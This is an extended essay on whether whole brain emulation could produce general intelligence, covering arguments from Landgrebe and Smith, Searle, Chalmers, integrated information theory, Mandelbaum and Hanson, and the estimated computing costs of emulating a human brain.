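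1. Artificial intelligence uses mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in a way that predicts its behaviour.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine as intelligent as a human being.
6. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.
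7. So artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence is impossible.
8. So there will be no "Singularity", in which machines become more intelligent than people and go on to build still better machines.

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, rejects the third step because engineers might produce the same abilities in another way, as aircraft fly without feathers. But if the second and fourth steps are true, they cast doubt on emulation even if another way exists.

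Landgrebe and Smith say statistical models fail for complex systems because averages over space and time lose essential information, and because what such a system does next depends on much more than its last one or two states. Turbulent water is one of the simplest examples they give. They say even an approximate model of such a system must fail, because the model's results "will deviate exponentially from reality".

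Rapaport's main reply is that "cannot" has two meanings here. It may mean that nobody *knows* how to model complex systems, or that no method *could* exist. The argument works only with the second meaning, and Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim to Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will finish. But they offer no such proof. They show that existing methods fall short, then cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport also notes that a textbook they rely on for their account of complex systems describes them as "algorithmic".

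He also objects that they ask for too much. They want a model of each person, detailed enough to show which molecules produce a certain memory. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it.

This second objection seems stronger, because it works even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about prediction. Suppose you start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, you get 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. If you start from 0.300001 instead, the gap between the two sequences roughly doubles at each step on average, and after about 20 steps their values are unrelated. The second sequence is then useless as a forecast of the first, but over a long run half the values in each are above 0.5, and no statistical test could identify the original.

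An emulation of Ann could be like the second sequence. It would soon say different things from Ann and be no use for predicting what she will order for lunch next March, but it could still talk, plan and learn as well as she does.

Landgrebe and Smith do have a point about errors in the rules, as opposed to errors in the starting state. Multiplying by 3.83 instead of 4, a change of about 4 per cent, typically turns the irregular sequence into a repeating cycle of three numbers. A brain model with a slightly wrong rule for strengthening synapses might likewise slide into something like an epileptic seizure, or stop learning. Real brains have many processes that correct such drift, and a good emulation would need to include them. That makes emulation difficult but doesn't prove it impossible.

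### Simulated storms and simulated proofs

In the 1980 article that introduced the Chinese room, John Searle denied that a computer simulation of a brain would have a mind, though he accepted that brains are machines and that computers might simulate them. He wrote that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and he saw no more reason to suppose that a simulation of understanding would understand anything.

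Searle adapted his Chinese room argument to brain emulation. A man who knows no Chinese opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, in which each junction stands for a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When he has opened the right valves, an answer in Chinese comes out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of the neurons' firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

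Chalmers agrees that simulated rain isn't wet. He says that a simulation preserves only the properties that depend on how a system's parts are organised, which wetness does not. A simulated computer is still a computer, because being a computer does depend on that organisation. For example, someone who plays an old console game on a laptop that simulates the console is really playing the game.

Intelligence seems to be like computation, which an emulation can really carry out, rather than like a storm, which it can only simulate. If the emulation of Ann writes out a proof that there are infinitely many primes, the proof is real and any mathematician can check it. If the emulation translates a letter, the recipient can read the translation. Rapaport argues that when a system deals in information, an emulation of it can be the real thing. A simulated hand can't make real coffee, but the emulation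 could control a robot's hand to do physical tasks.

Searle could answer that the proof means something only to the people who read it. Even if that is true, it concerns the emulation's understanding and not its ability, and an emulation employed as an engineer would still design bridges that stood up.

Some philosophers think behaviour isn't enough even for intelligence. Ned Block's example is a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that looks up every response in a gigantic table prepared in advance. Block thought such a machine had the intelligence of a toaster. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, updates the example by replacing a person's brain with a computer that searches a set of spreadsheets. Signals from the body's senses select a row, the row contains the instructions to the muscles, and another entry determines which spreadsheet to open next. The body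 behaves exactly as it would have with the original brain.

Pelczar disagrees. He argues that intelligence is what natural selection shaped brains for, and that it shaped them mainly for the behaviour they produce, so intelligence must consist in the way a brain's outputs depend on its inputs. He concedes that a critic could say intelligence also depends on *how* the brain produces those outputs.

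An emulation isn't like Blockhead, because it reproduces the brain's internal steps as well as its outputs. Of the four views that Pelczar describes, only one denies that it would have a mind:

| View | What a mind requires | Blockhead | Accurate emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | The right dispositions to behave | Has a mind | Has a mind |
| Input-output functionalism | A brain whose outputs depend on its inputs in the right way | Has a mind | Has a mind |
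| Mainstream functionalism | The right internal organisation as well | No mind | Has a mind |
| Organicism | Biological processes like those in our brains | No mind | No mind |

Block holds the last view. He points out that the only systems we are sure can feel anything work by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back. That is a reason for caution about whether an emulation would have feelings. An organicist can also refuse to call the emulation "intelligent", but it would still solve the same problems as the original brain.

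### Could an emulation act intelligently and feel nothing?

Chalmers thinks that an accurate emulation would be conscious, and argues for this with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace Ann's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, so she goes on saying that she is conscious. There are three possibilities:

- Her consciousness vanishes suddenly. Then a single neuron, or some part of one, would make the difference between a full mental life and none, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.
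- It fades gradually. At some stage Ann might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers finds it implausible that a person who was thinking normally could be so wrong about her own experience.
- It stays the same throughout. He concludes that this is by far the most plausible possibility.

The argument is persuasive but impossible to check, because the devices guarantee that Ann will say the same things whatever happens to her experience.

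Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, reject Chalmers's conclusion for software. They think a system's consciousness depends on how much its physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. They measure this with a quantity called Φ (phi). Suppose two lamps are connected so that, every second, each takes on the other's previous state. If you cut the wires, you lose information about what each lamp will do next, so Φ is greater than zero. If each lamp instead keeps its own state, cutting any wires between them makes no difference, and Φ is zero.

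According to integrated information theory, whether a computer is conscious depends on its hardware rather than its program. A brain's neurons have dense connections running in both directions, while each transistor in an ordinary computer affects only a few others, whatever program is running. Tononi and his colleagues analysed a very simple computer that simulates a network of four units. By their calculation, the network forms a single whole, but the computer divides into small parts with almost no Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch conclude that a perfect emulation running on ordinary computers could speak and act like a person while experiencing essentially nothing. They allow that a machine with physical connections like the brain's might be conscious.

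Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have more Φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness, than a human brain without doing anything intelligent. He took this as a refutation of the theory, but Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. If Tononi is right, a system can have either consciousness or intelligence without the other, and an emulation could be a brilliant mathematician without being conscious.

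Block's biological theory of consciousness leads to a similar result. One of his arguments uses a 1960 experiment in which George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. They could name only three or four of the twelve. But if a signal just after the letters vanished indicated which row to report, they could name three or four from that row, whichever it was. Block infers that people consciously see all the letters but can report only some, so being conscious of something is different from being able to use it in thought and speech. This would count against some functionalist theories, but it doesn't show that consciousness needs living cells, because an emulation of the visual system could also briefly hold more letters than it could report.

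### A body, hormones and other people

An emulated brain might not think well for long without sensory input. In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Canada paid students to lie in a small room wearing translucent goggles and cardboard cuffs, with a steady hum in their ears. Few lasted more than two or three days. The students did worse on mental tests, and many hallucinated. An emulation with no input at all might fare at least as badly.

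Some philosophers say that the body is part of the mind, so that walking and handling things are forms of thinking and not just aids to it. Others say the same about notebooks and phones. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, regards these views as a small obstacle. If they are true, they restrict the surroundings that an emulation needs, but not the material that it runs on. Anyone who could copy a whole brain could presumably also supply it with senses, limbs and some objects to use. A simulated storm would wet Ann's simulated body, in the sense that her emulated brain would receive the signals for cold, wet skin.

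There is also evidence that an adult can lose most bodily movement and remain intelligent. After a stroke in 1995, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little except his left eyelid, which he blinked to dictate a book. But his brain had developed in a body that could move, and it still received hormones through the blood and signals from his organs.

Simulating these signals would probably take much less computation than simulating the brain. A model needs only the level of each hormone in the blood. The vagus nerve, which carries much of the signalling between the gut and the brain, has around a hundred thousand fibres, far fewer than the million that leave each eye. As with the brain's own chemicals, the harder part is finding out how neurons respond.

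Other people are harder to replace. In a study that began in Bucharest in 2001, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children in orphanages to stay or to move to foster families. At four and a half, the children who stayed had an average IQ of 73, and those who moved averaged 81. Children who had always lived with their own families averaged 109, although that group wasn't chosen at random. This is strong evidence that a brain needs company to develop its full abilities.

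An emulation of the adult Ann would already have her upbringing stored in its synapses, but an emulation of a newborn would have to grow up. Rapaport mentions Turing's 1950 suggestion that people might educate a machine like a child, and thinks that an artificial intelligence may need a childhood in human society. Simulating companions for the emulated child would take a lot of computation, because a convincing friend would need to be roughly as intelligent as a person. Real people could keep it company instead, but then the emulation would have to run at about normal speed, and its childhood would last as long as anyone else's.

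### Mandelbaum's doubts about emulation as a short cut

Mandelbaum grants for the sake of argument that every mental event is a physical event and that a Turing machine could in principle reproduce what neurons do. But he doubts that emulation is an especially promising route to artificial intelligence, and he thinks its problems reveal "fissures" in computationalism, the view that the mind is a kind of computer.

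He says emulation appeals to people because it seems to let them copy a mind from its connectome alone, without understanding it. But a connectome leaves out hormones and neuromodulators, and in the roundworm *C. elegans* neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse.

This leaves two possibilities. If consciousness needs the brain's own biology, no emulation will be conscious. If the mind instead depends on functions below the level of neurons, an emulation could have a mind, but researchers would have to collect and understand much more than a wiring diagram. Emulation would then lose much of its advantage over other ways of building an intelligent machine.

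Mandelbaum then argues that a lack of consciousness could damage intelligence too. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If the emulation feels nothing, it may want nothing and so have no reason to act. It may also lack beliefs, because many philosophers think a belief is partly a state that combines with desires to produce action. In that case, the emulation would be a "giant calculator" that nobody knew how to control.

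This last argument doesn't work for an accurate emulation. When Ann is thirsty, certain neurons fire and she gets up for a glass of water. If the emulation copies those neurons and everything that affects them, it will get up too, whether or not it feels thirsty or really wants the water.

The worry is much more serious for a copy of the connectome alone. In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter described mice they had bred to be unable to make dopamine. The mice seemed normal at first, but within a few weeks they almost stopped moving and eating, and they starved unless the researchers treated them with L-dopa, a drug the body turns into dopamine. An emulation that left out dopamine might do equally little, even with a very good map of the synapses.

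Modellers could add the effects of dopamine, which Sandberg and Bostrom always expected to be necessary. They would need to know what dopamine does to each type of neuron, but they wouldn't need a theory of what it is to want something. Mandelbaum is therefore right that a wiring diagram is not a shortcut to a working mind, though emulating a mind might still require much less understanding than designing one from scratch.

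## How general would an emulated mind be?

An exact emulation of Ann's brain could learn whatever Ann could, and nothing else. It would respond to lessons as she would, apart from the kind of random variation her own brain has, so any lessons that could teach one of them a task could teach the other. The emulation would therefore be a universal explainer if people are, as Deutsch believes, and specialised if people are, as LeCun believes.

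An emulation inherits the limits of one person's brain at one age, but not those of the person's body. An emulation of a man with no hands, for example, might learn the piano with robotic hands. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects that scanning will destroy the brain and that the first people scanned will be at the peak of their careers. He expects younger people, who learn better, to be scanned later. In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, he said the typical emulation would be "as sharp and capable as the very best humans in the world". A critic on Econlib (2016) replies that Hanson's whole analysis depends on who gets emulated, and expects people to copy the most "robot-like" workers instead. In both cases, unaltered copies would stay within the human range of ability.

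But engineers can change software in ways that surgeons can't change a brain.

### Running a thousand times faster

Hanson uses the term "kilo-em" for an emulation that runs at a thousand times human speed, and so experiences a year in about nine hours. In his book's chapter *Variations*, he estimates that most emulations would eventually run within a factor of four of this speed.

| Task | Time for a person | Time for a kilo-em |
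|---|---|---|
| Take a three-year degree | 3 years | 26 hours |
| Do a trillion arithmetic steps by hand | 32,000 years | 32 years |
| Read the strengths of all Bob's synapses | 1.5 million years | 1,500 years |
| Notice, by watching, that a lamp lights when an odd number of a particular thousand nerve fibres are active | almost certainly never | almost certainly never |

The extra speed helps with the degree, the arithmetic and the reading, because a person with enough time could do them. It doesn't help with the lamp, because a kilo-em would see the same meaningless flickering as anyone else, only in slow motion. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge made a similar point in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight.

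Even when time is the only obstacle, a thousandfold speed-up can be less useful than it sounds. The standard method for the travelling salesman problem takes about twice as long for each extra city, so a kilo-em could handle 39 cities in the time a person needs for 30. The arithmetic would also still feel like 32,000 years to the em doing it. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible with experience and stop being competitive after a few centuries of their own time, so a series of younger copies would have to take over.

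The outside world doesn't speed up either. If a kilo-em moved an ordinary robot's arm for half a second, the movement would seem to take over eight minutes. A kilo-em biologist would wait what felt like decades for a two-week experiment. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson argues that fields which depend only moderately on physical processes can compensate by spending more. That seems right for mathematics and software, but less so for research on ageing.

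It is also doubtful whether a kilo-em is feasible. Hanson thinks the cost of running an emulation would be roughly proportional to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay, puts the maximum at about five times human speed. The model it considers advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. To run a thousand times faster than a human, a kilo-em would have to finish each step in a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so thousands of chips spread around a data centre couldn't all exchange signals within a step. Specially designed hardware might do better, because nerve signals take several milliseconds to cross a real brain, so distant chips wouldn't need to communicate at every step.

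### More memory

An emulation with a built-in calculator and notepad could multiply ten-digit numbers instantly, but so can a person with a calculator on the desk. Such aids mostly make people faster at things they could already do on paper.

Enlarging working memory itself might do more. Some arguments may make sense only to someone who can think about twenty connected ideas at once. People often get round this limit by learning to treat several ideas as one, as chess players do with familiar groups of pieces, but nobody knows whether that always works. Nobody knows how to enlarge working memory either. It seems to depend on activity in many regions of the brain, and isn't a separate part like a laptop's memory chip.

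If engineers could give an emulation of Ann ten times her working memory, they could test Deutsch's claim that people lack only speed and memory. The claim would gain support if the emulation quickly understood theories that Ann had failed to understand. If it understood no more than she did, that would count against the claim, although Deutsch could reply that it needed still more memory.

### Copying into teams

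Hanson's favourite example of copying is to train one emulation as a lawyer and then make a billion copies, all of them good lawyers. Each copy starts with the original's memories and then develops separately. This saves a great deal of training, but if the original would never think of a certain approach to a problem, the copies probably wouldn't either.

Copies help when success depends on luck. Suppose Ann has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting on a certain idea in a year. If random variation makes a million copies of her think independently, at least one has a 63 per cent chance of having the idea that year. The owner could then keep that copy and make more of it. But if Ann's brain can't represent the idea at all, none of the copies will have it.

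Teams can also combine different skills. One copy could train as a heart surgeon while another learned Hungarian and a third studied jet engines. Hanson also expects teams to mix copies of different people with different styles of thinking. Such a team could have the breadth of a university, but its members would still have to communicate with each other, because nobody knows how to merge what two copies have learned into one mind.

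Differences in speed between emulated minds might make communication easier. A viewer's comment on *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101* describes an example from one of Hanson's talks, in which a single boss running at about 21 times normal speed coordinates 64 teams of four. An ordinary company of that size might need several layers of managers, who could misunderstand one another. But the boss would still have human abilities, and would have only a third as much time for each team as a normal manager with one team.

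### Editing and retraining

Editing is the change most likely to extend what an emulation can learn, and the hardest to make. Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive, so engineers will find a limited set of useful tweaks, perhaps enlarging or shrinking particular regions, but won't be able to reorganise a mind. *Variations* suggests that tweaks may not add much value even as more become feasible.

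There is some evidence that small changes to a brain are more likely to do harm than good. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that common drugs alter people's emotions or impair their memory, and that a change to a single unit of one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might resemble someone who had taken a drug for years.

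Engineers could test edits on copies of an emulation and discard any that failed. Hanson thinks emulations could save a backup at least every five minutes of their own time. Natural selection, which involves no understanding, turned an ape's brain into a human one in about six million years. The same process at a thousand times the speed would take 6,000 years, but engineers who chose their edits deliberately could presumably work much faster than natural selection.

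Engineers might also copy only part of a brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that it is much easier to get some of a brain's capabilities into a computer than all of them. A program with only some of them might recognise objects very well but be unable to plan, so successfully copying part of a brain wouldn't show that the resulting program was generally intelligent.

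Backups would also allow an experiment that is impossible with living people. If Ann fails to learn a task, she can't forget her lessons and start again, but researchers could restore her emulation to the same starting point and try ten thousand ways of teaching it. If all of them failed, that would be much better evidence of a real limit than anything psychologists have now.

### When an altered emulation stops being evidence about people

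If an altered emulation discovers the rule for the lamp, whether that is evidence about human intelligence depends on how it was altered. If engineers only ran Ann's emulation faster, the discovery shows that Ann could have found the rule with enough time. But if they added a circuit that detects patterns across thousands of fibres, it shows only that the altered mind could find the rule.

One test is to have the altered emulation teach an unaltered copy of Ann. If the unaltered copy can learn the rule and use it, with as much time and paper as it needs, the rule is within human understanding, even if no human would have discovered it. Most people could learn and use the lamp rule, because it is easy to state. If the unaltered copy could never follow the explanation, the discovery would be evidence about a different kind of mind.

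There is no sharp point at which changes turn one kind of mind into another. Deutsch thinks that changes to an ape's neurons could give it a human intellect, but this wouldn't show that apes can understand physics. A human mind with extra memory is harder to classify, because Deutsch would still count it as human, while Martin Rees could fairly call it something new.

### Is copying the brain the shortest route to general AI?

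Chollet links the question of how to build AI to how general human intelligence is. If universal intelligence exists and human intelligence is an example of it, reverse-engineering the brain could be the shortest path to it, and AI research would have a single answer. If human intelligence is instead a broad ability that works for human tasks "but not much else", AI research has no final answer. Researchers have to choose which tasks matter and will naturally choose human ones. The brain would also be one design among many.

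Chollet takes the second view, and so in effect do LeCun, Yampolskiy, and Goldfeder and colleagues. Deutsch's position implies the first, since he thinks people already run a program that can produce any explanation. Hassabis is harder to place because he thinks people are general but says the same of AI foundation models, so for him the brain can't be the only good design.

Legg proved that every computable predictor fails on some sequence, so no brain contains a universal algorithm in the strictest sense. Deutsch could still be right in a looser sense, but even then, copying a brain wouldn't necessarily reveal the algorithm. An emulation would run it along with everything else Ann's brain does, and researchers would still have to find out which parts mattered. If such an algorithm exists, other researchers might discover it without looking at brains.

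### Emulations and AI built without brain scans

Emulation once provided the clearest argument that a machine could be generally intelligent, because the argument assumes only that the brain is a machine that a computer can imitate. AI systems now provide more direct evidence. By late 2026, systems trained on text, images and computer code, without brain scans, could converse on almost any subject, write working software and complete the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. However, they learned largely from human writing, so they aren't independent of human minds, and they don't show that machines can match people at everything.

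An accurate emulation would be stronger proof than an AI system in one respect, because it would have every ability Ann has, including any that nobody had thought to test. Testers can check an AI system only for abilities they have thought of. The emulation would therefore rebut the belief that people have some hidden ability no computer could reproduce.

General intelligence alone wouldn't make emulations useful workers. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, running one would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Memory accounts for most of this. At about 20 bytes for the state of each synapse, including what it needs for learning, 170 trillion synapses would take up about 3.5 million gigabytes. Each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so an emulation would need about 40,000 chips. The lower figures assume that engineers can delete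 the weakest synapses, which nobody has shown to be safe.

At the middle estimate of $40,000 an hour and five times normal speed, an hour of the emulation's own time would cost $8,000. The essay concludes that emulations would cost tens to hundreds of times more than people for the same thinking, and far more than AI systems. "Distilled" emulations, which are smaller networks that imitate a full one, might be much cheaper, though nobody knows by how much. Even so, according to the essay, neither kind is likely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. These calculations relied heavily on the AI model Claude, so the exact figures need some caution.

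Cheaper computing would help emulations compete with people but not with AI systems, which would get cheaper too. If prices fell by a factor of 100, the $8,000 hour would cost $80, less than many lawyers charge. A simpler brain model would help more, because it would reduce the cost of the emulation alone. But even a model that used only 4.7 bits for a synapse's strength and 36 bits to identify the neuron it connects to would need about 6,400 chips to store 10^14 synapses, unless someone found a more compact way to store the wiring. If emulations also have to track the chemistry inside neurons, they will cost far more.

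A better objection is that AI might stop improving before it matches people at everything, and emulations could then do the remaining work. Hanson predicted in 2016 that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived, so emulations would be in high demand for a long time. That now looks unlikely, because AI has advanced quickly and Schons forecasts the first human emulation in the late 2040s at the earliest. The essay also describes the rules for how synapses change over hours and days as the most uncertain part of emulation, and an emulation couldn't learn a new job without them.

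Governments could also restrict AI so severely that emulations would have little competition. The essay accepts that emulations would be most valuable in this case, but considers a worldwide ban unlikely to last long enough for anyone to build them.

Finally, some people might pay more for a mind they trust. An emulation of a respected judge would presumably have the judge's values, whereas an AI system's values depend on its training. According to the essay, an emulation would not obviously be more trustworthy, since people are not always trustworthy themselves and a small copying error could alter the judge's personality. Schons began studying emulation partly because he hoped it could help AI systems share human values. He is now less sure because AI is developing so fast, and he puts more weight on using emulations to study the brain and to try out experiments before running them on living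 animals.
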